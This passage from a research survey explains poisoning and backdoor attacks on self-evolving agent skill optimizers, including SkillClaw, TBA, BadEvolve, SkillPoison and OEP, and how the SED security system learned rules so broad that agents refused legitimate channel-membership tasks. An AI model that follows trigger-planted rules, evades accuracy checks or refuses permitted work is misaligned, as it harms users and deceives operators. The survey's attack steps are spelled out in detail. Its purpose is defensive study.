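On SkillClaw, results varied considerably with the optimizer model. GPT-5.4 wrote the planted behavior into the skill in 70 of 100 trials, MiniMax-M2.5 in 87, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 94, Qwen3.5-35B in 95, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-122B in all 100. Much of GPT-5.4's better result comes from one behavior, the change of software source, which it adopted in only 7 of 25 trials. It adopted the other three behaviors in 63 of 75 trials (84%), so an operator who switched to it would still have a serious problem.

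The attack also worked when the optimizer had to create a spreadsheet skill from scratch. In a separate test with four models, the behavior appeared in 490 of 600 new skills. In the main experiment, the optimizer had to respect the text of an existing skill, but this didn't provide much protection.

### One record, two records, three records

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted records and the size of the batch.

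| Planted records | Records in the batch | Planted share | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 6.7% | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0 of 5 |

The first three rows show that the records reinforce each other. One record succeeds in 20% of trials. If the records acted independently, two would succeed in 1 − 0.8² = 36% of trials and three in 1 − 0.8³ = 49%, but the observed rates were 84% and 100%. Most of the increase comes with the second record.

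One record in 30 and three records in 100 make up almost the same share, yet the success rates were 20% and 88%. With 25 trials each, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 9% to 39% and 70% to 96%, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. (The five trials in the last row say little. Even with a true rate of 20%, five failures in a row would happen about a third of the time.)

A limit on each contributor's share is therefore a weak safeguard. If the operator caps each person at 5% of a batch, one person can contribute one record to a batch of 30, and an attack with one record usually fails. In a batch of 100 the cap permits five records, and three were almost always enough. The rule would offer less protection as the product became more popular and its batches grew.

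The additional honest records probably make so little difference because they don't contradict the planted ones. Nobody in the 97 ordinary spreadsheet sessions performs the attacker's extra step, so those sessions contain no record of it doing harm. An optimizer can easily conclude that the step matters in situations the other 97 users didn't encounter. Hillel and colleagues gave a similar explanation for votes in weight training.

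SkillClaw's grouping also concentrates the planted records, much as reading only failures concentrated the false complaints to the shop. Suppose users produce 10,000 sessions a day, spread evenly over 500 skills. Three planted sessions about one skill would make up 0.03% of the day's records but 13% of that skill's group (3 of 23).

The system has this weakness because it is meant to learn from patterns and ignore accidents, and three consistent records look like a pattern. Ma and colleagues pool many users' records because one person rarely supplies enough evidence to tell a general improvement from an odd case.

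An operator could require more repetition, say ten similar records before any change. The attacker would then need ten, but so would honest users, so a correction to a rarely used skill might take months. As with SkillOpt's batches, repetition is good evidence only if the records are independent, and the text of three sessions may not show that they all came from one person. Chen and colleagues also piloted a gate that checks who supplied the records.

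### Why one system accepted unsafe advice and the other rarely did

Turning off security checks was the most successful behavior on SkillClaw and by far the least successful on Trace2Skill. The attack succeeded in 177 more trials on SkillClaw than on Trace2Skill, and this behavior accounts for 118 of that difference. Across the other three behaviors, the attack succeeded in 400 of 450 trials on SkillClaw (89%) and 341 of 450 on Trace2Skill (76%), so Trace2Skill's resistance to them was fairly modest.

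Chen and colleagues attribute the contrast to what each optimizer looks for. SkillClaw's optimizer looks for what people did in sessions that went well. If three users turned off a check and finished their work, the session summaries can present turning it off as part of the normal procedure. The researchers gave Trace2Skill only failed runs, which its error analyst examines for what was missing. Leaving a security check on is rarely a convincing explanation for a wrong spreadsheet, and the advice to turn it off looks like a relaxation of the rules.

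A missing cleanup step or a wrong software source is easier to accept as the cause of a failure, which would explain why those two behaviors did best on Trace2Skill. The error analyst tried to confirm its fixes, but this evidently didn't stop them, perhaps because a requirement is hard to disprove when the only evidence for it is the record itself.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the two systems also differ in how they merge lessons. The low figure of 28 in 150 also applies only to failures. Trace2Skill normally learns from successes too, and its success analyst reads a run once without testing anything, so unsafe advice in a successful run might get through much more often. Until someone tests advice from successful runs, operators can't safely assume that Trace2Skill resists this kind of advice in general.

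### What the trials left out

Chen and colleagues switched off both of SkillClaw's optional checks, the test before publication and a judge that rates the quality of sessions. The test is also off by default in the public software, but it was a central part of the system that Ma and colleagues evaluated, where it ran nightly.

Nobody knows how many of the 546 poisoned skills the checks would have stopped. The quality judge checks for good work, and the planted sessions described tasks that ended well. The nightly test compares task results, which an unwanted extra step doesn't necessarily make worse. The optimizer also writes one update from the whole batch, so the planted rule may arrive together with real improvements from the 27 honest records. A gate that accepts or rejects the update as a whole would then either let in the planted rule or block the improvements too. The shop had the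 same problem with Rewrite B, which contained two good changes and a bad one.

A small test is consistent with this concern but doesn't confirm it. An agent with a poisoned skill fully solved 20% of the 100 spreadsheet tasks that had supplied the records, compared with 18% without any skill. The poisoned skill was apparently of some use, but a difference of two tasks is well within chance, and the test didn't include a skill written from clean records for comparison.

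The trials also stopped once the skill was written. To cause harm, an agent would still have to load the skill and follow the bad rule, and its other safeguards might block the action. *Practice Makes Unsafe* measured those later steps under different conditions. All 21 combinations of agent and optimization method produced unsafe skills, but only 15 caused harm in a new session. The 91% therefore measures how often instructions were contaminated, not how often an agent would act on them. Each trial covered only one cycle, so it couldn't show whether agents that follow a poisoned skill produce new records that support it.

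The trials used harmless markers in place of real harm, which was necessary for safety but may have made the attack easier. The test of "deleting source files" involved a temporary folder, and the test of "turning off security checks" used toy settings. Even a careful engineer might approve a step that cleans up a temporary folder. The optimizer accepted that step in 139 of 150 trials, but it might have been more likely to reject an instruction to delete a customer's original files.

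## 2026: attacks through submitted tasks and through real successes

Chen and colleagues' attacker supplied finished records of agent runs. An operator can prevent this by learning only from its own agents' runs, so that outsiders can submit tasks but not records. In August and November 2026, two research groups showed that a task can still lead the operator's own agent to produce a misleading record. Two other groups, in May and October, misled optimizers with records in which the agent's answer was correct.

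### TBA: the agent produces the bad example

Luo, Wang and Shu (2026), in *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, studied an attacker with an ordinary user's access. The attacker can send tasks and see the answers, but can't read the skill, edit a trajectory or choose which trajectories the optimizer reads. Their Trajectory Backdoor Attack (TBA) uses a fixed set of hand-made tasks that lead the agent to do the normal work and also perform an extra action the attacker wants. The trajectory records both, and the optimizer may write the extra action into the skill as part of the procedure.

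The action depends on a trigger, as it does in the backdoors that dishonest raters can plant. Here the trigger is a phrase in the task or the name of a worksheet. Luo and colleagues give the example of a spreadsheet agent that edits an invoice correctly but also replaces the payment account whenever a certain phrase appears. To profit from such a rule, an attacker would have to get the phrase into someone else's task, perhaps by sending a company a document. The experiments used harmless actions, such as adding a line to the answer.

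The researchers tested SkillOpt and Trace2Skill on spreadsheet tasks and two sets of questions. In the main runs, the optimizer learned from 40 trajectories, half of which contained the trigger. An attack counted as successful only if the agent both performed the action and solved the task. The average attack success rate was 45.6% on SkillOpt and 51.1% on Trace2Skill. When the researchers wrote the rule directly into a skill file, the rate was 51.7%, so controlling the tasks was nearly as effective as controlling the file.

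These rates look moderate mainly because the model solved only about half of the tasks that contained the trigger. It performed the action in 91% of the tasks it solved on SkillOpt and 98% on Trace2Skill. With GPT-5.5, the ASR rose to about 70% on both systems. Luo and colleagues conclude that stronger models amplify the attack, but most of the increase came from GPT-5.5 solving more tasks, which automatically raises the ASR. GPT-5.5 performed the action in 98% and 100% of the tasks it solved.

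Even when only five of the 40 tasks (12.5%) contained the trigger, the average ASR on SkillOpt was 39.4%. After up to five further updates on honest data, the ASR was still between 42% and 47%. The rule presumably survived because ordinary tasks don't contain the trigger and so provide no evidence against it.

Safeguard versions of two open OpenAI models gave no reliable protection. The attack success rate was 10.6 points lower with the smaller model but 3.9 points higher with the larger one.

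### BadEvolve and the four stages of an attack

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, replaced the hand-made tasks with an automated search. Their method, BadEvolve, lets the attacker rehearse on a private copy of the skill-writing system and revise the poisoned tasks according to where the attack failed. They divide an attack into four stages:

1. *Induction*: the optimizer writes the rule into a skill.
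2. *Activation*: the agent loads that skill when a task contains the trigger.
3. *Following*: the agent obeys the rule.
4. *Effect*: obeying the rule produces the outcome the attacker wants.

The probabilities of the stages multiply, as they do for the three conditions that Chen and colleagues named. Those conditions all concern induction, and the earlier trials stopped at that stage. Lin and colleagues also measured whether agents acted on the rule. In one rehearsal with questions about Wikipedia tables, the optimizer wrote the rule into the skill in 80% of runs. The agent always loaded the skill and then obeyed the rule 99% of the time, so the overall rate was about 79%.

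In that case the only real obstacle was induction, but attacks also failed at later stages. One optimizer found nothing wrong with the extra line in the poisoned answers, but it focused on errors elsewhere and never wrote a rule about the line. In another case the rule reached a skill, but the agent loaded no skill. In a third, the agent loaded the skill but left out the extra line.

An attacker who sees only the final outcome can't tell these failures apart. To measure the effect of this, the researchers also built an attack that adapts TextGrad to revise poisoned tasks based on the overall success rate. Some revisions helped at one stage but hurt at another. In one run, the induction rate rose from 40% to 80% while activation fell to zero. Defending is easier because blocking any one stage stops the attack.

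### Results on four skill-writing systems

Lin and colleagues tested four systems with the open model Kimi-K2.5 on spreadsheet tasks, questions about Wikipedia tables and questions about US Treasury documents. They added 20 poisoned tasks to 40 honest ones (33% poisoned), or to 50 for the Treasury documents (29%). They repeated each optimization three times and tested the resulting skills on 100 new tasks, with and without the trigger. In the main experiments the attacker wanted the agent to produce a harmless extra output. The table gives the ASR for each system, averaged over the three sets of tasks.

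| System | How it learns | TBA | Attack guided only by outcomes | BadEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace2Skill | Merges lessons from many runs | 31% | 16% | 77% |
| SkillGrad | Edits one skill and accepts every edit | 11% | 32% | 83% |
| SkillOpt | Edits one skill and rejects edits that lower a test score | 59% | 22% | 84% |
| A-Evolve | Keeps several skills, which the agent loads as needed | 50% | 42% | 75% |
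| Average | | 37.6% | 27.8% | 79.6% |

SkillOpt's test on separate tasks gave no visible protection. BadEvolve did about as well there as on SkillGrad, which has no test. (For SkillOpt, Lin and colleagues cite a paper by Rao and Kalluru rather than the one by Yang and colleagues. The version they describe accepts an edit that leaves the score unchanged, while Yang and colleagues require an improvement.)

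The differences between systems are uncertain. Many of the individual results are close to 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, as you would expect if the rule got into the skill in none, one, two or all three runs and the agent then nearly always obeyed it. The overall average is more reliable because it is based on 36 runs.

The comparison with TBA also somewhat favors BadEvolve, because TBA's tasks were fixed while BadEvolve could adapt to each system. TBA still reached 97% in one setting and 96% in another, but its rates were near zero elsewhere.

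An attacker needs a lot of preparation to get BadEvolve's results. They have to know which skill-writing system the operator uses, have access to the honest tasks it learns from, and have more tasks for testing. With the published settings, the search takes about 30 full trial runs of the optimization. Supplying a third of the tasks would also be hard in a busy product, but it might be feasible for a rarely used skill. Lin and colleagues tried between one and 40 poisoned tasks in two settings and found that the attack generally succeeded more often with more poisoned tasks.

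In these tests, the attacker didn't need to know which model the operator used, so keeping it secret would not have helped. Across four settings with Kimi-K2.5 as the victim, the average ASR was 84.6% when the researchers rehearsed the attack on three other models and 81.9% when they rehearsed on Kimi-K2.5 itself. The rehearsals used the same skill-writing system as the victim, so it is unknown whether keeping that system secret would help.

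### Why an accuracy check misses the hidden rule

Poisoning lowered accuracy on tasks without the trigger by an average of 1.1 percentage points. An operator could hardly notice this drop with 100 test tasks, because at 80% accuracy the standard error of the measured accuracy is 4 points.

A larger test set wouldn't solve the problem, because the rule applies only when the trigger is present. Suppose a share t of the test tasks contains the trigger, and the rule spoils a share d of the answers that would otherwise be correct. If c is the normal accuracy, the measured accuracy falls by

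t × d × c

An operator who doesn't know the trigger will usually have a test set in which t is zero, so the measured loss is zero even if the rule spoils every answer it affects. If the trigger occurs naturally in one task in a thousand, the operator needs about 3,000 test tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one that contains it (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). A single wrong answer among 3,000 would look like an ordinary mistake.

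In the main experiments, d was also close to zero, because the extra output left the answer intact. Accuracy was at most 3.3 points lower with the trigger than without it. An operator who checked only the answers would have missed the attack, even with a test set full of triggers. The operator would have to examine what else the agent did, such as which files it changed or which addresses it contacted.

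A score test can still block a poisoned update by luck. In one set of five rehearsals, SkillOpt's test rejected the rule once. In the next round, BadEvolve attributed the rejection to the optimizer combining the rule with other edits that lowered accuracy. Clean accuracy also fell by 5.9 points in one of the 12 main settings, which might have alerted an attentive operator. Both warnings came from side effects that an attacker can try to remove.

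The step in SkillOpt that ranks proposed edits was a more promising safeguard. It dropped an early version of the rule because the rule had "no impact on answer correctness". That is a good reason to leave an instruction out of a skill, and it can be applied without knowing the trigger. But the step judged the rule by how the tasks presented it, and a later version of the tasks got past this step.

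### Wrong answers when the trigger appears

Lin and colleagues also tried to make agents give wrong answers, which is harder because the optimizer is supposed to reward correct ones. Here the ASR is the share of questions the agent answered wrongly with the trigger, among those it answered correctly without it. With A-Evolve and the questions about Wikipedia tables, BadEvolve's ASR was 80.0% on Kimi-K2.5 and 54.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Sonnet, TBA reached only 3.2% and the outcome-guided attack 18.0%. BadEvolve changed accuracy on clean questions by no more than 0.2 points with either model. In a test with Trace2Skill and Kimi-K2.5, its ASR was 34.0%.

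One question asked how many victories a motorcycle racer had in 1994 and 1995. The agent correctly added 11 and 13 to get 24, but answered 25 because the skill's final step changed the result when the trigger was present.

The optimizer accepted this step because the attacker had also set the reference answers for the poisoned tasks to the altered ones. The optimizer relied on those answers to score runs, so it counted a run as a success if it included the step and as a failure if it gave the true answer.

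Control over the reference answers is a strong assumption. A customer who sends a request doesn't normally decide what counts as the right answer, but contributors to a public task collection may, and so may users whose corrections the operator adopts without checking. The poisoned tasks behind the 79.6% average for extra outputs kept the true reference answers, so that result doesn't depend on this assumption.

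Anyone who read the skill could easily find the rule. In the strongest run, A-Evolve created a separate skill whose text included the trigger and an instruction to apply the extra step only when the trigger was present. Skills learned from clean tasks had no step that depended on a table's caption. Even a reviewer who didn't suspect an attack could question why a caption should change the arithmetic.

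### SkillPoison: real successes and the wrong lesson

An operator might respond by learning only from runs whose answers it has verified independently. This would keep out false reference answers, but the optimizer could still apply a correct lesson too broadly.

Suppose the online shop's assistant correctly refunds some customers without asking for an order number, because they are logged in and have only one order. The optimizer might conclude from these records that the assistant should never ask for an order number. All of these records support that rule, but it is wrong for most other customers.

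The harm occurs when the skill leads the agent to use a behavior in situations where it is wrong. A verified success comes from a situation where the behavior was right, so it doesn't show whether the skill also applies the behavior where it is wrong. A hundred such successes would make the skill look more reliable without testing it where it fails.

*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) turned this into an attack. The attacker chooses which verified successes the optimizer learns from and attaches explanatory notes, but can't change the runs, the outputs or the verification. An ordinary customer can't do this, but a contractor who assembles the records might be able to, as might a member of a shared pool who decides which sessions to upload. The attacker supplied 15 records per test, apparently everything the optimizer had to learn from.

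In one of these records, the agent had to decide whether two sentences about an actress meant the same thing. The main difference was that one gave her date of birth as "4 June" and the other as "June 4", so the agent correctly said yes. The attacker wanted the optimizer to learn that sentences with the same words have the same meaning. That rule fails for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog".

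The researchers tested Trace2Skill and AutoSkill, another skill-writing system, with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. A case counted toward the attack success rate (ASR) if the agent solved it without the attack, failed it with the attack, and showed signs of the unwanted behavior.

| Task | AutoSkill: accuracy without and with attack | AutoSkill: ASR | Trace2Skill: accuracy without and with attack | Trace2Skill: ASR |
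|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 94% → 24% | 74% | 92% → 13% | 71% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 80% → 58% | 18% | 79% → 4% | 96% |
| Write data-analysis code | 54% → 44% | 31% | 54% → 36% | 37% |

The attack success rate of 95.71% that Zhang and colleagues give in their summary is the highest of six results, which average 54%. With GPT-5.5, the average over the same six settings was 32%, so a stronger model was less vulnerable here.

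The steep falls in accuracy come from test cases chosen because the agent might misuse the behavior in them, so they don't measure the loss on ordinary work. In the first task, the shortcut was wrong every time. An operator with such cases in its test set would have noticed the damage immediately, but a test set made of tasks like the 15 records would show nothing wrong. The attack has no secret trigger, so a sufficiently varied test can find it, but the same test would miss BadEvolve's rule.

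The attacker's notes were essential. On AutoSkill's first task, accuracy was 24% under the full attack and 96% when the researchers removed the notes that credited the behavior for the success. It was also 96% when they kept the notes but did not arrange the records to support the same lesson across different types of task. Selected successes alone therefore did little damage in this setting. An operator would lose little by withholding such notes from the optimizer, which already has the record and the verified result.

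The researchers had looked for a subtler attack because optimizers often rejected more obvious ones. In a preliminary test, they ran PoisonedEvolution and a similar attack nine times each on each of the two systems. Of the 36 attempts, the optimizers rejected 24, kept part of the behavior in nine and adopted it completely in three. PoisonedEvolution never succeeded completely, although most of the trials that Chen and colleagues ran on Trace2Skill had succeeded. The two tests differed in their details, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that success rates don't depend on the system alone.

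### OEP: correct answers with alarming warnings

*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, May 2026) studied a related attack on agents that reflect on past conversations and store general rules in a shared memory. An ordinary user submits unusual problems with correct solutions, but the method in each solution fails on most normal problems. The user adds a plausible warning that any other method would have terrible consequences. The agent may then adopt the unusual method as a general precaution.

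With GPT-4o, the ASR was 59% on grade-school mathematics, 52% on medical questions and 72% on tasks that require software tools. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 91% to 40%. In the tool tasks, the main harm was wasted work. The agent needed 2.9 steps per task instead of 1.2, while accuracy fell from 98% to 87%. Measuring only whether tasks succeed would miss most of this loss of availability.

Without the warnings, the correct solutions had little effect, with an attack success rate of 15% in mathematics, 10% in medicine and 18% with tools. As in SkillPoison, the optimizer overgeneralized mainly because of an unverified claim that accompanied a verified result.

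Wang and colleagues tested two defenses on the mathematics problems. A filter for malicious prompts left the ASR almost unchanged at 59%. A language model that checked inputs and memories for harmful, false or illogical content lowered it to 40%. It also lowered the ASR of four older attacks to below 15%, because their records contained something recognizably wrong. An OEP record contains a correct solution and a plausible warning, and the error arises only when the agent turns them into a rule.

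The attack had little effect when most of the records in a batch were ordinary, and it was strongest when all of them came from the attacker. Ordinary records evidently weakened it because they showed the usual method working, whereas the ordinary spreadsheet sessions in the SkillClaw trials didn't contradict the planted step. When Zhang and colleagues adapted OEP to their own tests, its attack success rate ranged from 0% to 21%.

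Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent should look for a wider range of test cases before it turns an experience into a general rule. This addresses the actual weakness by testing the rule in situations the original record didn't cover. However, it won't catch a rule with a secret trigger unless one of the new cases happens to contain that trigger.

Agents can also lose track of when a rule applies without any attack. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) describes agents that learned to ignore irrelevant objects in cluttered tasks, then applied the same rule in clean environments. In some cases they worked out the right result but declined to write it down. Retrieving the rule was associated with failing the task, but this does not prove that the rule caused the failure. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines how an attacker can cause this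 kind of error deliberately. A security system correctly identifies a real attack but learns a rule so broad that it also blocks legitimate actions.

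## 2025 and 2026: optimizers that write safety instructions

Security instructions are text too, so an optimizer can write them if its metric rewards resisting attacks. But a prompt that makes the model refuse every request would stop every attack, so the metric must also count how many legitimate requests still succeed.

### AEGIS: attack and defense prompts in turns

*AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) studies a university course in which a language model graded essays and some students hid instructions in theirs to get full marks. The researchers set two optimizers against each other. One rewrote attack prompts to raise the grade and escape detection, and the other rewrote the prompt of a detector that labels each essay as manipulated or clean. They took turns for eight rounds, each working against the best prompt the other had found so far. Both learned from written criticism of their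 errors, much as TextGrad does.

The detector's score was

S = ½D + ½C

where D is the share of manipulated essays it flags and C is the share of clean essays it passes. A detector that flags every essay scores only 0.5, and so does one that flags none.

The researchers then tested the detector on 143 manipulated and 100 clean essays from real students.

| Detector's prompt | Manipulated essays flagged | Clean essays passed |
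|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 64% | 91% |
| AEGIS at the start | 8% | 99% |
| AEGIS after two rounds | 75% | 88% |
| AEGIS after eight rounds | 84% | 88% to 89% |

Most of the improvement and nearly all of the false alarms came in the first two rounds. The final prompt told the detector to report a manipulation whenever the intent was ambiguous.

Compared with the handwritten prompt, AEGIS caught many more manipulated essays but raised two or three more false alarms per 100 clean ones. That seems a good exchange, but a score with equal weights doesn't show how many honest students would be accused. If 5 essays in 100 contained a hidden instruction, the final prompt would flag about four of them and ten or eleven honest ones, so most accusations would be wrong. The share of wrong accusations would be no lower with the handwritten prompt.

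The final prompt's effectiveness also depended heavily on the model using it. The researchers had optimized it for GPT-4.1-mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 98% of the manipulated essays with the same prompt, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano caught only 15%.

Students could not influence this optimizer because a language model wrote the training essays, the attacks came from the researchers' program, and the students' essays appeared only in the final test.

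### GEPA against planted memories

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that remember facts about their users. An attacker hides an instruction in a document. When the user asks about the document, the assistant stores a false fact, such as a preference for a certain brand, and may act on it weeks later.

The researchers used GEPA, which revises prompts based on run records and written feedback, to write an instruction that they added to the assistant's system prompt. The training data contained both attacks and legitimate requests to remember something, and GEPA received feedback whenever a candidate instruction blocked a legitimate request. Candidates lost points if they were longer than 1,200 characters. The finished instruction lets the assistant save a memory only if the user typed the request, and tells it to treat any request inside a document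 as data.

On 100 new attacks, GPT-5.4 wrote to its memory in 1% of cases with GEPA's instruction and in 86% with a handwritten warning. For Kimi-K2.5, the figures were 38% and 94%. These percentages measure how often the assistant used its memory tool, which isn't quite the same as how often the attacker's false fact was in memory afterwards.

The weak result for Kimi-K2.5 is surprising because GEPA had trained on that model. GPT-5.4 wasn't part of the training, though the smaller GPT-5.4-nano was. GEPA's instruction had also handled all 24 validation cases correctly, half of them with Kimi-K2.5. But the validation cases used the same attack as the training, while the final test used one that the researchers had optimized against defended assistants. The perfect validation score was therefore weak evidence of how the instruction would perform against a new attack.

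The study's main comparison uses the newer Kimi-K2.6 and counts only memories that match the attacker's intended meaning. The table shows the results for 500 false facts meant to influence conversations. The researchers optimized the adapted attack using knowledge of the defense's format.

| Defense | GPT-5.4: ordinary attack, adapted attack | Kimi-K2.6: ordinary attack, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
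| Handwritten warning | 97%, 93% | 87%, 99% |
| GEPA's instruction | 0%, 3% | 6%, 65% |
| Markers around the document and a reminder | 70%, 84% | 5%, 3% |

The two models needed different defenses. Markers around untrusted text, similar to the tags that Zhao and colleagues tested, protected Kimi-K2.6 well and GPT-5.4 poorly. Once the attacker adapted, GEPA's instruction protected GPT-5.4 well and Kimi-K2.6 poorly. An operator therefore can't rely on results from another model.

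GEPA's instruction did not seem to interfere with normal use. When users asked directly for something to be remembered, all six models tested used the memory tool in at least 69 of 70 cases. But none of these requests came with a document, so Pulipaka and colleagues didn't test requests to remember something from an uploaded file, which an overcautious assistant would be most likely to refuse.

### SED: rules learned from successful attacks

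AEGIS and GEPA learned from attacks that researchers had prepared. SED (Self-Evolving Defense) keeps learning while an agent is in use, so anyone who attacks the agent also supplies training data. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, describe the following cycle:

1. A judge model reads the whole trajectory after each run and decides whether it was harmful.
2. If it was, the optimizer writes one or more rules. Each rule states when it applies, what to look for and how to respond.
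3. The software adds the rule to a collection, where it may merge similar rules or place several under a more general one.
4. For each new task, the software selects up to three relevant rules, plus the general rules above them, and adds them to the system prompt.

SED stores nothing from harmless runs, so the optimizer learns what went wrong but has no examples of similar actions the agent should still perform.

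SED reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 49.0% to 0.42% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter injected instructions while using tools. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, still completed 90% of its tasks when there was no attack, and its completion rate during attacks rose from 44% to 88%.

On another benchmark, AgentHarm, SED's rules slightly reduced performance on legitimate tasks. The researchers took 14 rules that SED had learned from harmful tasks and applied them to legitimate ones. Refusals rose from 0% to 5.1%, and the score for useful work fell from 66.9% to 64.7%. When SED kept learning during the legitimate tasks, the score fell to 63.1%, because the judge labeled some of them harmful and SED then wrote rules that blocked similar legitimate tasks. In one of the tasks labeled harmful, the agent had to pay an investigator through a service on the dark web.

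*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes another such defense. Its system-prompt optimizer also learns from failures and is instructed to write the smallest possible set of general security rules. A short list is easier to review, but a general rule is more likely to apply to legitimate work.

### One attack and a rule that was too broad

Noor and Jiang (November 2026) deliberately provoked such a rule in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*. Their agent ran on a Nemotron model in AgentDojo's simulation of Slack, a workplace chat service. The attacker hid an instruction in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED's judge correctly labeled the run harmful.

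The optimizer often wrote a rule that treated membership changes in general as unsafe, when it should have written one to ignore only those requested by untrusted content.

The researchers compared this with a version of SED that had learned from an ordinary injection but not from the membership attack, and repeated each condition ten times. The agent completed all 50 legitimate membership and invitation tasks without the membership attack, but 18 of 50 after the attack. In every repetition after the attack, it wrongly refused at least one task. Unrelated tasks still succeeded every time. The original injection failed in all 60 trials, although it had succeeded in all six trials without SED.

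In a second set of ten repetitions, the agent completed 52% of the membership tasks instead of 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. One successful attack was enough to cause the damage, and further attacks didn't broaden the rule. As the agent handled more honest requests, its success on the membership tasks recovered to between 60% and 65%. But the rule stayed in memory, and requests to add several people at once remained a problem.

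The published SED code for AgentDojo uses the benchmark's security check to choose which runs to learn from. A real deployment has no such check, so Noor and Jiang let SED's judge choose them instead. If the original AgentDojo results came from the published code, they don't reflect the judge's mistakes.

### Why the attack rate looked perfect

A narrow rule and a broad rule can stop exactly the same attacks:

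| Request | Rule against membership changes that untrusted content asks for | Rule against all membership changes |
|---|---|---|
| A web page tells the agent to add an outsider | Refused | Refused |
| A manager asks the agent to add a colleague | Done | Refused |
| A manager asks for a summary of a channel | Done | Done |
| Attack success rate | 0% | 0% |

An operator who watches only the last row will think the security system has learned from an attack and now blocks it every time. If the operator's log counts every refusal as a blocked attack, the manager's failed request may even look like more protection.

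The agent's overall success rate might not reveal the problem either, just as an accuracy check can miss a rule with a rare trigger. If membership requests make up 2% of the agent's work, a fall from 100% to 36% on them lowers the overall rate by only about 1.3 percentage points. To detect the drop, the operator has to test legitimate requests that resemble the attack.

The attacker gains no access, but people who need access to a channel can't get it. This is a loss of availability, as in OEP, where false warnings made agents overcautious. Here the warning is true, so checking whether the attack happened wouldn't prevent the damage.

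### What didn't work for the attacker

Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct ways to corrupt SED, and all of them failed:

- They tried to get the attacker's instructions copied into a stored rule. The optimizer wrote a defensive rule instead of copying the text.
- They filled the memory with other material to crowd out a useful rule. SED selects rules by relevance, so it still found the useful one.
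- They added related rules in the hope that the software would combine them into an unsafe one. It kept or strengthened the protection.
- They placed false reports of successful attacks in the agent's data, for example as audit logs and receipts. The judge believed none of the ten.
- They divided a harmful action into steps that looked harmless. The judge recognized the harm in all three cases.

These results are reassuring about the judge. In the October 2025 experiments, an optimizer often accepted scores that an attacker had typed into a query. SED's judge looked at what the agent had done, so the attacker needed a real success rather than a false claim. But the tests were small. Even if one forged report in four could fool the judge, ten in a row would still fail about 6% of the time.

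An attacker also needs an agent that follows the injection, and three newer models didn't. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 each resisted all 16 attempts, eight in Slack and eight in a banking simulation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted 16 attempts in the banking simulation, but the paper gives no Slack figures for it. Nemotron followed 15 of 16 injections, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b followed 13. The three resistant models did nothing harmful, so SED had nothing to learn from and legitimate requests weren't affected.

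This is strong evidence that the attack doesn't work everywhere, but it doesn't show that the newer models are immune. On a different test platform, Le and colleagues found that injections hidden in the content a model read succeeded 26% to 41% of the time against an undefended Kimi K3, and 32% to 50% of the time against GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, depending on the type of work. An attacker who can try many injections needs only one to succeed, though that one would also have to lead the optimizer to draw too broad a rule.

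### False alarms without an attacker

The same fault can occur without an attack. Noor and Jiang found that SED's judge sometimes labeled legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful. Examples included adding a colleague from the same company, summarizing a restricted channel for someone with permission to read it, and making an ordinary change to a data field. SED can then learn a restrictive rule from legitimate work.

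The researchers didn't measure how often this happens. Continued learning on legitimate tasks caused a further loss of 1.6 percentage points on AgentHarm, which suggests that the effect may be modest overall, but it could still be serious for people whose requests the agent refuses.

The judge was therefore better at rejecting false evidence of harm than at recognizing permission. An outsider might exploit that weakness without injection, by making legitimate requests that look suspicious until the judge flags one. The experiments didn't test this.

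### Two remedies for broad rules

Noor and Jiang tested two changes to how SED writes rules. The first gives the optimizer a matched legitimate example along with the harmful run, so that it can identify which difference matters. For the membership attack, the example could be a run in which an authorized user asks the agent to add someone.

The second is an update gate that looks for overly broad rules before they take effect:

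1. A language model invents eight legitimate requests for the same type of action, such as adding one person, adding several, or inviting someone from outside.
2. A fixed check looks for rules that forbid an action without considering who asked for it. A model also checks whether the new rule would block the eight requests.
3. If the rule is too broad, the optimizer rewrites it, at most twice.
4. The gate accepts the rewritten rule if it still detects the original attack and is no longer too broad. If no version passes, SED keeps the narrowest one that detects the attack.

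| Share of legitimate membership tasks completed | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| After the attack, no remedy | 52% | 44% |
| With a matched legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| With the check for broad rules | 88% | 60% |
| Without the attack | 100% | 100% |

The figures for gpt-oss-120b cover only the two tasks it could reliably do before the attack. The original injection never succeeded in 60 trials under either remedy, so neither remedy appeared to weaken the protection.

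Neither remedy is clearly better. With Nemotron, the matched example recovered 30 of the 48 lost percentage points and the check recovered 36, a difference within the range of chance. With gpt-oss-120b, the matched example recovered 28 of the 56 lost points and the check recovered 16.

The check removes the need to find a suitable example by hand. It also covers more situations. With Nemotron, the agent could add several people at once in 8 of 10 repetitions with the check, but in only 3 of 10 with a single matched example. A similar check could supply the false refund claims that were missing from the shop's batch, although someone would have to specify which refunds are legitimate.

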